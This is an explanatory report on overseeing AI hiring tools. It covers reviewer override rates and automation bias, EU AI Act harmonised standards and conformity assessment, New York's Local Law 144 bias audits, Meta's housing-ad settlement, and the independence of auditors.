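The override rate looks like the most objective fact in the table, and it is probably the easiest to misread. Suppose the software now recommends "invite" or "reject" for 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reviews each recommendation before it takes effect. She agrees with 990 and overrules ten. These three situations all produce that result:

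| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she overrules | Right ones she overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful recruiter | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| Weaker model, deferential recruiter | 100 | 10 (10%) | 0 |
| Weaker model, recruiter who overrules at random | 100 | 1 (1%) | 9 (1%) |

More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that she overrules, and *w* the share of right ones that she overrules:

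override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

A log of her decisions gives the left side of the equation. The quantity that matters for oversight is *c*, which nobody can calculate without knowing the other two.

An investigator can measure *c* directly by planting errors. Suppose she takes 50 old applications and attaches to each a "reject" based on somebody else's résumé. If the recruiter corrects 45 of the 50, *c* is probably between 78% and 97%. If the recruiter corrects five, it is probably between 3% and 22%. Fifty files are therefore enough to tell a careful recruiter from a deferential one. However, the planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, because a recruiter who notices that a forklift driver's file contains a dentist's résumé may still miss an unfair penalty for a career break.

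Another test works without knowing the right answers, which helps in hiring, where they are rarely known. Recruiters review 400 old applications and see the software's recommendation for a randomly chosen half. If their decisions match the recommendation in 99% of the cases where they see it and 80% of the cases where they don't, then seeing it changed the outcome in about 19% of cases. This is good evidence that the software influenced the recruiters, but not that it did harm, since the changed decisions may have been right.

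Deferring to the model can be sensible. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, the recruiter on her own is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 100 mistakes. If the recruiter overrules it whenever she disagrees, she corrects 95 of those mistakes but also reverses 495 correct decisions, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. A regulator who treated a low override rate as a breach could easily push companies into making worse decisions.

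That is a strong objection to a minimum override rate but a weaker one to human review, because the calculation assumes that the recruiter has only the model's inputs. If she can ask the rejected applicant about the four years at home, she has information that those inputs lacked, and her disagreement is worth much more. This is perhaps the best justification for the weight that the Amsterdam court gave to an interview.

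### What experiments show about reviewers

Experiments with simulated AI advice suggest that investigators should not assume human reviewers are attentive. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

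Professional expertise only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. All of them could see the image, had the authority to disagree and had at least some training, so they would have done well on the first three rows of the table above.

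Not every experiment supports this. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This does not show that people review an algorithm's advice effectively, because someone who defers equally to software and to colleagues is still a poor check on either.

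This evidence weakens the defence Uber offered in Amsterdam, that a competent person approved every decision, though it cannot prove that a particular recruiter deferred to a particular score. The logistics company would be in a better position if it had planted errors in its own process and kept results showing that its recruiters caught most of them.

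## Standards bodies and certifiers: what conformity establishes

The logistics company would have to design that test itself. A European standard on human oversight, still in draft, may eventually describe one, but the committee writing it will not look at the company's recruitment round. Applying a standard to a particular product or organisation is up to the provider, a private certifier or a notified body.

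### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The AI Act's high-risk rules work in the same way. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

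1. **Request.** The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in 2023, and amended the request in 2025 to fit the final Act. It covers ten areas, including data quality, transparency, human oversight and quality management.
2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, without a vote.
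3. **Adoption.** The draft goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, before CEN and CENELEC adopt it.
4. **Citation.** The Commission compares the standard with the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, authorities have to presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

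Providers don't have to use the standards and can show compliance in other ways. But the presumption is valuable because, according to the European Commission's guidance, it leaves public authorities "to disprove conformity". Under the GDPR, by contrast, the company has to demonstrate that it complies.

### One standard cited, the others in draft

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all five steps. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

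A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, aimed mainly at Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents, among other things. An auditor could check most of this without scoring any résumés. The vendor needs a procedure for testing the scorer, but having one doesn't establish how the scorer performed.

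It is also unclear how much the presumption adds here. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself. Article 17 is not among them. While the standard was still a draft, Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* said only that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17.

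The standards closest to the principles of fairness, transparency and human oversight are less advanced. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft, with a German edition dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German consultation ended on 7 October 2026 |

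DIN (2026), the German standards body, gives the dates for bias and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the transparency draft, which will contain requirements and guidance for providers in any sector.

The bias draft may not define unfairness. According to DIN's summary, it sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text relies heavily on those specifications, a vendor whose specification doesn't rule out penalising employment gaps could measure bias carefully and still leave the penalty in place. The summary doesn't show how heavily the text relies on them.

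### Who assesses the system

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who has to check a high-risk system before release, once these duties apply.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other uses in Annex III | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, such as remote facial recognition | The provider alone, if it has fully applied cited standards; otherwise a notified body |
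| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, normally a notified body |

No outsider has to examine the résumé scorer before employers use it, whether or not any standards exist. The vendor will check its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE marking on the product.

For biometrics, the standards affect whether an outside body must assess the system. With only the quality management standard cited, the maker of a facial recognition system could not rely on cited standards for requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, so it would need an assessment by a notified body. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute for standards, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use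 the system, the market surveillance authority does this assessment instead.

A notified body examines an AI system much more closely than most certifiers do. It reviews the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and it can demand further tests or run them itself. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. Its decision is a finding about one particular system, usually made before anyone has used that system on real people. The provider also chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

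### When an authority disagrees

Suppose that in 2028 the vendor sells a new version of the scorer that follows every cited standard, and a market surveillance authority suspects that it still puts women at a disadvantage. The presumption of conformity does not stop the authority from investigating. It has at least three ways to act against the vendor:

- It can show that the vendor did not really follow the standard, for instance because the vendor tested on résumés that contained no employment gaps.
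- It can show that the vendor followed the standard but that the standard falls short of the Act. When authorities report a breach to the Commission and other member states under Article 79, they have to indicate whether a shortcoming in a standard caused it.
- It can accept that the scorer complies with the Act and still require the vendor to remove a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 82 allows this.

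An authority that finds a breach sets a deadline for the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the product. If the vendor does nothing, the authority can restrict the product on its national market. Another member state or the Commission then has three months to object. If either does, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

Member states and the European Parliament can also object to the standard after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The rejected applicant can complain about the scorer, but she cannot start this procedure.

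### A certified company with a failing model

Companies can already get a certificate under an older international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. Private certification firms audit the organisation and issue the certificate. Companies that only use AI, such as the logistics company, can also be certified under this standard, whereas EN 18286 is for providers.

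The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If nobody challenges a biased tool for scoring job applicants, it may be a small risk to the employer but a large one to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of a system's effects on individuals and society, but it gives the organisation a lot of freedom in how it responds to them.

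Suppose the logistics company wants the certificate. Its AI policy promises fairness, and an internal procedure defines this as inviting the same share of suitable women as of suitable men. The company tests a large forklift recruitment round:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable, in the company's judgement | 2,000 | 350 |
| Invited, all of them suitable | 1,200 | 210 |
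| Share of suitable applicants invited | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all applicants invited | 30% | 21% |

The company has met its own objective exactly. It records the result, and a manager reviews it. The certifier confirms that the company set an objective, measured its performance against it and followed its procedures, and so has no reason to refuse the certificate.

But the impact ratio is 0.70, and with this many applicants the gap is far too large to be due to chance. If a rejected woman sues in the United States, the certificate does little to help the company justify its selection method, because the certifier did not check whether the company's definition of a "suitable" driver was relevant to driving a forklift. If the company counts people with long gaps as unsuitable, its fairness test hides the problem she is complaining about.

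The certifier may not have looked at the scorer, because auditors of management systems work with samples. If the company uses 30 AI systems and the auditor picks five at random, the chance that the scorer is left out is 25/30, or about 83%.

A certificate is still some evidence that the company had a process for noticing bias, which the South Wales Police lacked in the *Bridges* case. That could help a company accused of carelessness, but a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on how careful the company was. The company's records can also help the applicant, whose lawyers would find the disparity they need in the last row of the table.

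### Two judgments on what a standard is

A dispute over a cracked building led the EU's Court of Justice to consider whether a private committee's text can be law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from a supplier, Irish Asphalt. When the floors and ceilings cracked, the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral in the rock, and sued the supplier under Irish sales law. A harmonised standard covered this kind of rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the standard's effect.

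In October 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. Its main reasons were that citation in the Official Journal gives the standard legal effects, and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors its drafting. The Court can therefore interpret harmonised standards. If two companies disagreed about what a clause on bias testing means, the Court's interpretation would prevail over that of the committee that wrote it.

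The Court also held that the presumption in favour of rock that met the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was good enough under the sales contract. This holding is probably more useful to the rejected applicant. By analogy, a vendor that conforms to every AI Act standard would still have to answer a claim under equality law, because the presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements.

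In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law.

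EN 18286 was cited in October, so people should now be able to get it from the Commission without buying it. But DIN sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 and the human oversight draft from €105.20. These sums are trivial for a vendor, but they can add up for a small charity that wants to follow ten standards at the drafting stage, when its comments could still change something.

The European Commission argues that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect before its citation. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, points out that the Court took no position on whether the public should see minutes and lists of participants.

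### Should private committees write the tests?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards are written. It argued that a few large companies dominate the process, and that standards with legal effects on fundamental rights should be written under rules on openness and balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

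Outsiders can't easily check whether industry dominates JTC 21, because its membership list doesn't show whom the experts work for. Its code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal each other's affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. In reply to a complaint, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That is some evidence against dominance, but the Commission has no official statistics. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose them. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft the text.

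Groups outside industry have a role. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

The dispute sharpened in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures because the standards were late. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. An equality body could therefore use the enquiry to point out a flaw in a fairness measure, and the uncorrected draft could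 still go to the Commission for citation.

CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, and national members can still reject it at that stage. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission had also planned to check all the drafts before their enquiries. Those checks should catch some problems earlier. Delay would also leave companies facing the Act's duties without knowing how to meet them.

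The Commission justifies industry's role mainly by its expertise, since turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know how the systems work. Companies are also the main users of those specifications. This argument is convincing for questions such as what a log should record or how to make a test reproducible, but much less so for whether a fairness test should compare selection rates or error rates. Engineers can explain why the two measures conflict, but they have no special authority to decide which one fairness to rejected applicants requires.

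Under the Commission's checklist for standards, committees should not interpret legal requirements, but the standards they write should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to see how a committee could do both for a broad requirement like human oversight. If it sets a minimum number of planted errors that reviewers must catch, it has interpreted the law, but if it leaves the number to each provider, the provider can choose arbitrarily.

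Consensus protects minorities from being outvoted and makes companies more willing to use the resulting standard. But it can also push a committee towards requiring each company to document its own measure of fairness, because people who can't agree on a single measure can usually agree on that.

Predictability is perhaps the best argument for standards. If a bias standard required an impact ratio of at least 0.80, the vendor could test the scorer before selling it, and every competitor would have to meet the same threshold. A standard that only requires the vendor to choose and record a threshold doesn't provide this predictability. Even a fixed threshold would give limited assurance, because a court applying equality law could still find unlawful discrimination at a ratio of 0.85.

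On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, ruled on the complaint and found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her reasons were that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. Her inquiry was about the Commission's supervision, so she did not decide whether a committee like JTC 21 should be choosing a measure of fairness at all.

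## Audit firms: what an audit opinion establishes

When a standard doesn't specify a measure of fairness, someone has to choose one before testing the résumé scorer. Audit firms often choose it with the clients who pay them. The logistics company could hire a firm to examine the scorer, then publish the result on its careers page. The meaning of that result depends on five parts of the audit.

| Part | What it determines | What it might be for the résumé scorer |
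|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What the auditor compares the system with | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 for women |
| Object | What the auditor examines | Version 3 of the model, as the company used it in 2026 |
| Evidence | What the auditor can see and test | All 2,000 scores, with each applicant's sex |
| Independence | Which ties the auditor has to the companies | No other work for the vendor or the employer |
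| Opinion | What the auditor concludes, and how firmly | The scores met the criteria, with reasonable assurance |

An audit opinion on version 3 of a model doesn't cover version 4. An audit firm that sees only the vendor's summary tables can't tell whether the vendor left out some applicants.

The criteria determine whether the audit can have a bad result. Suppose the firm calculates an impact ratio of 0.70. If the criteria require at least 0.80, the firm has to report that the scorer failed. If the firm's task is only to calculate the ratio, a correct calculation completes it, whether the ratio is 0.70 or 0.95.

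A failed audit establishes a breach of the law only if the law contains the same criteria as the audit, and even then a regulator or court would normally have to confirm the result.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the best-known law on AI audits, sets no pass mark. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

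DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how auditors calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor uses each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women or white men. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

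The scoring rate can hide a disparity because it doesn't depend on the employer's cutoff score. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the logistics company in New York. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 450 | 550 | 0.82 |
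| Are among the 200 whose résumés recruiters read | 78 | 122 | 0.64 |

The rule requires only the figure in the first row, which looks much better than the one in the second row, but the second is closer to what matters to the applicants.

The audit must normally use historical data from real recruitment. Several employers can pool their data, as long as each one that already uses the tool contributes its own. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, for which DCWP has set no requirements. The auditor may not guess applicants' sex or race from other information.

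An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor during the audit. It also cannot have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count, or no paid auditor would qualify. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### Why a low ratio is not a violation

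According to the city's FAQ, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaching the law.

In one of the worked examples in DCWP's rule, an employer uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, far below the four-fifths guideline, but nothing in the example suggests that the employer has to act. Chance could explain the result for Asian women, since there are only 12 of them, but the rule would treat a ratio of 0.33 based on 12,000 women the same way.

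DCWP can therefore find that an employer had no audit, did not publish the summary or failed to notify applicants. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer must publish its ratio even if it is 1.00, and a ratio of 0.33 does not itself break the law.

DCWP refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law. Local Law 144 also leaves applicants free to sue. A published ratio of 0.40 could help the rejected applicant's lawyer show an initial disparity, which she would otherwise struggle to do. This gives an employer with bad results a strong reason not to publish them.

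### What students found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report.

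The study does not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, sent their notices by email, or put the report where the students didn't find it. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are in breach.

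Much of the uncertainty comes from how the tool is defined. DCWP's rule covers an employer that relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The logistics company would probably be covered, because the score alone determines which résumés go unread. An employer that weighted the same score and work experience equally would not be covered. Two employers can therefore use identical models and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the rule covers it.

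The published reports also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. In interviews for a companion study, people who work at audit firms said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Those interviews are anecdotal, and auditors may remember the bad cases best, but the accounts fit employers' incentives. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a poor ratio could reasonably decide that hiding it is less risky than publishing it.

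### What the published audits contain

The most thorough study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), in which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Gerchick and one co-author work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team has released its data and code.

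In this sample, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.80, which is compatible with the earlier study's finding that nine of 386 ratios were that low. The earlier study had 13 different reports, so each contained about 30 ratios on average. If 2.3% of all ratios are low and they occur at random, the chance that a report of 30 ratios has at least one is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. Employers can therefore truthfully say that nearly all ratios are above 0.80, and critics can truthfully say that about half of the audits contain a warning sign.

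Missing data makes either claim hard to rely on. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are unknown, a group's true selection rate could be as low as

selected ÷ (known applicants + *x*)

or as high as

(selected + *x*) ÷ (known applicants + *x*).

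For example, suppose an employer selects 128 of 400 men (32%) and 120 of 400 women (30%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.94. The employer doesn't know the sex of another 200 applicants. If they were all women and none was selected, the women's rate would be 120 of 600, or 20%, and the ratio would be 0.63. If they were all women and all were selected, the ratio would be 1.67.

Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the missing people are very unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still far more than the share of low ratios in the earlier study.

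Other problems make it hard to connect an audit with a particular employer's use of a tool:

- 16% of the reports used test data. In some audits, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone.
- Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same underlying analysis. The rule allows pooling, but a reader couldn't tell how much of the data came from each employer.
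- 86% of the audits did not show when the employer had started to use the tool, although the law requires this.
- Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor that the researchers could find in 2024. Some employers had put the new report at the old address, so the old results were gone.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, violations of the city's rules seem to cause only a small part of these problems. An audit can follow the rules and still reveal little about whether an employer discriminates. A stricter agency would therefore fix some of the problems, but the city would have to change its rules to fix the rest.

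### How well the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32.

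Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which does such audits and would gain customers from tougher enforcement. Their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

The gap between one and 17 suggests that DCWP's check was superficial, but the 17 are only suspected violations. DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully, so nobody with authority has confirmed or dismissed them. The sample also came from lists of companies that had already published an audit, so it could not include employers that broke the law in the most obvious way, by publishing nothing.

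DCWP mostly waits for complaints, and its then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received many. The Comptroller's staff found one possible reason. They called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The commissioner also testified that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for this law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office had the expertise, but according to the Comptroller, DCWP did not consult it when judging possible violations.

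DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but did not agree to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could do so but rarely did.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect the city's own employees, but adds no pass mark to Local Law 144. Levine's staff may catch more employers who skip the audit, but they still can't penalise an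 employer under Local Law 144 for a ratio of 0.40.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A 2022 US settlement shows what an outside review can do when it has numerical targets. The US government sued Meta over how its algorithms delivered housing ads. An advertiser might aim an ad at women and men equally, but the algorithms could still show it mostly to men. Meta settled at once, paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a new delivery system.

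As the Justice Department explains, the new system has to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who actually see it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing ads by sex, and for 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity.

Meta could fail this review. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience for an ad but 35% of its actual audience, the 15-point difference would exceed the limit. If more than 83 of every 1,000 covered ads exceeded it, Meta would miss its target. The agreement was part of a court judgment, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* reports that the department had said it would resume legal proceedings if the system did not work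 as promised.

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department accepted. For its first report, in June 2023, Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data that it had created itself, and verified that Meta had met the targets. Such a test can reveal mistakes in the calculations but not problems with Meta's real data. Guidehouse later also examined how Meta sampled the people eligible to see an ad. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024.

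Meta's method for estimating race would not be allowed in a New York hiring audit. It calculates probabilities from people's surnames and where they live, and counts someone as a member of a group if the probability reaches 50%. The method gets some people's race wrong, but it lets the reviewer include people who did not state their race, whom New York's auditors have to leave out.

Meta could meet its targets without informing more people about a home, because the targets measure shares of the audience. Suppose 7,000 men and 3,000 women see an ad that equal numbers of each were eligible to see. Meta could remove the difference by showing the ad to 4,000 fewer men, without showing it to any more women. Missing a target would have meant that Meta broke the agreement, but it would not have shown that Meta had discriminated. No court decided whether the original algorithms broke the law.

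### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission is investigating Grok, goes further than New York because it requires the auditor to reach a verdict. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must conclude, with reasonable assurance, whether the company complied with each of its duties under the Act. The overall opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes it negative.

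Several platforms received negative opinions in the first round of audits, published in late 2024. A platform whose opinion is not positive has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The opinion doesn't bind the Commission, which can investigate a platform that passed or decline to fine one that failed.

A platform gets a negative opinion if it fails to assess a serious risk to children, but also if it breaches a minor reporting duty, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions to interpret the opinion. Auditors can easily check whether a platform published a report on time, but they need a benchmark to judge whether it took "reasonable" measures against a systemic risk. The Act does not supply one, so a platform can pass because its auditor accepted a lenient benchmark.

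### Proposals for auditing frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models have fewer duties of this kind. A California bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed a year later, does not require developers to involve outside evaluators, but they must disclose to what extent any were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks.

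In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues published a proposal called *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. Its four levels of assurance range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

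The levels would make it easier to see how closely an auditor looked, but they don't set the criteria for judging the developer. If those criteria come from the developer's own safety framework, the audit can find that the developer broke a commitment, which a New York bias audit can't do. But a developer that promised little would pass easily. Even an auditor with full access to a model would still need somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable.

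### Audit-washing and its remedies

Critics speak of *audit-washing* when a company presents a weak audit as proof that its system is fair. Gerchick and colleagues give an example from New York. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently did not show the number of applicants in each group.

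Critics are mainly concerned that the client pays the auditor. A firm that reports bad news may lose the next contract, and the client can usually find another auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the auditor passes every tool, since clients with failing tools may have kept their reports private.

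The Digital Services Act deals with part of this conflict, though the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor may not provide the platform with related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

Accreditation would address auditors' competence more than their financial incentives. A public body could require auditors to show that they understand the statistics, and revoke their accreditation after serious errors. This should stop anyone from auditing a tool with random scores. But accreditation would do little to stop a firm from choosing the more flattering of two acceptable methods to keep its client.

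Auditors of hiring tools face a separate problem of access, because employers mostly rent their software. *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Local Law 144 puts the duty to obtain an audit on the employer alone. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. A similar duty for vendors would let an auditor find out whether a tool penalises employment gaps, although vendors would want protection for their trade secrets.

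Publishing audits helps outsiders check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public website with the tool's version number. Employers could then no longer replace an old report unnoticed. But the website would not reveal employers that never submit an audit. To find them, the agency would need to know who uses the tools, perhaps by requiring vendors to list their customers.

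The most direct remedy for the conflict of interest is to stop clients from choosing their auditors. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

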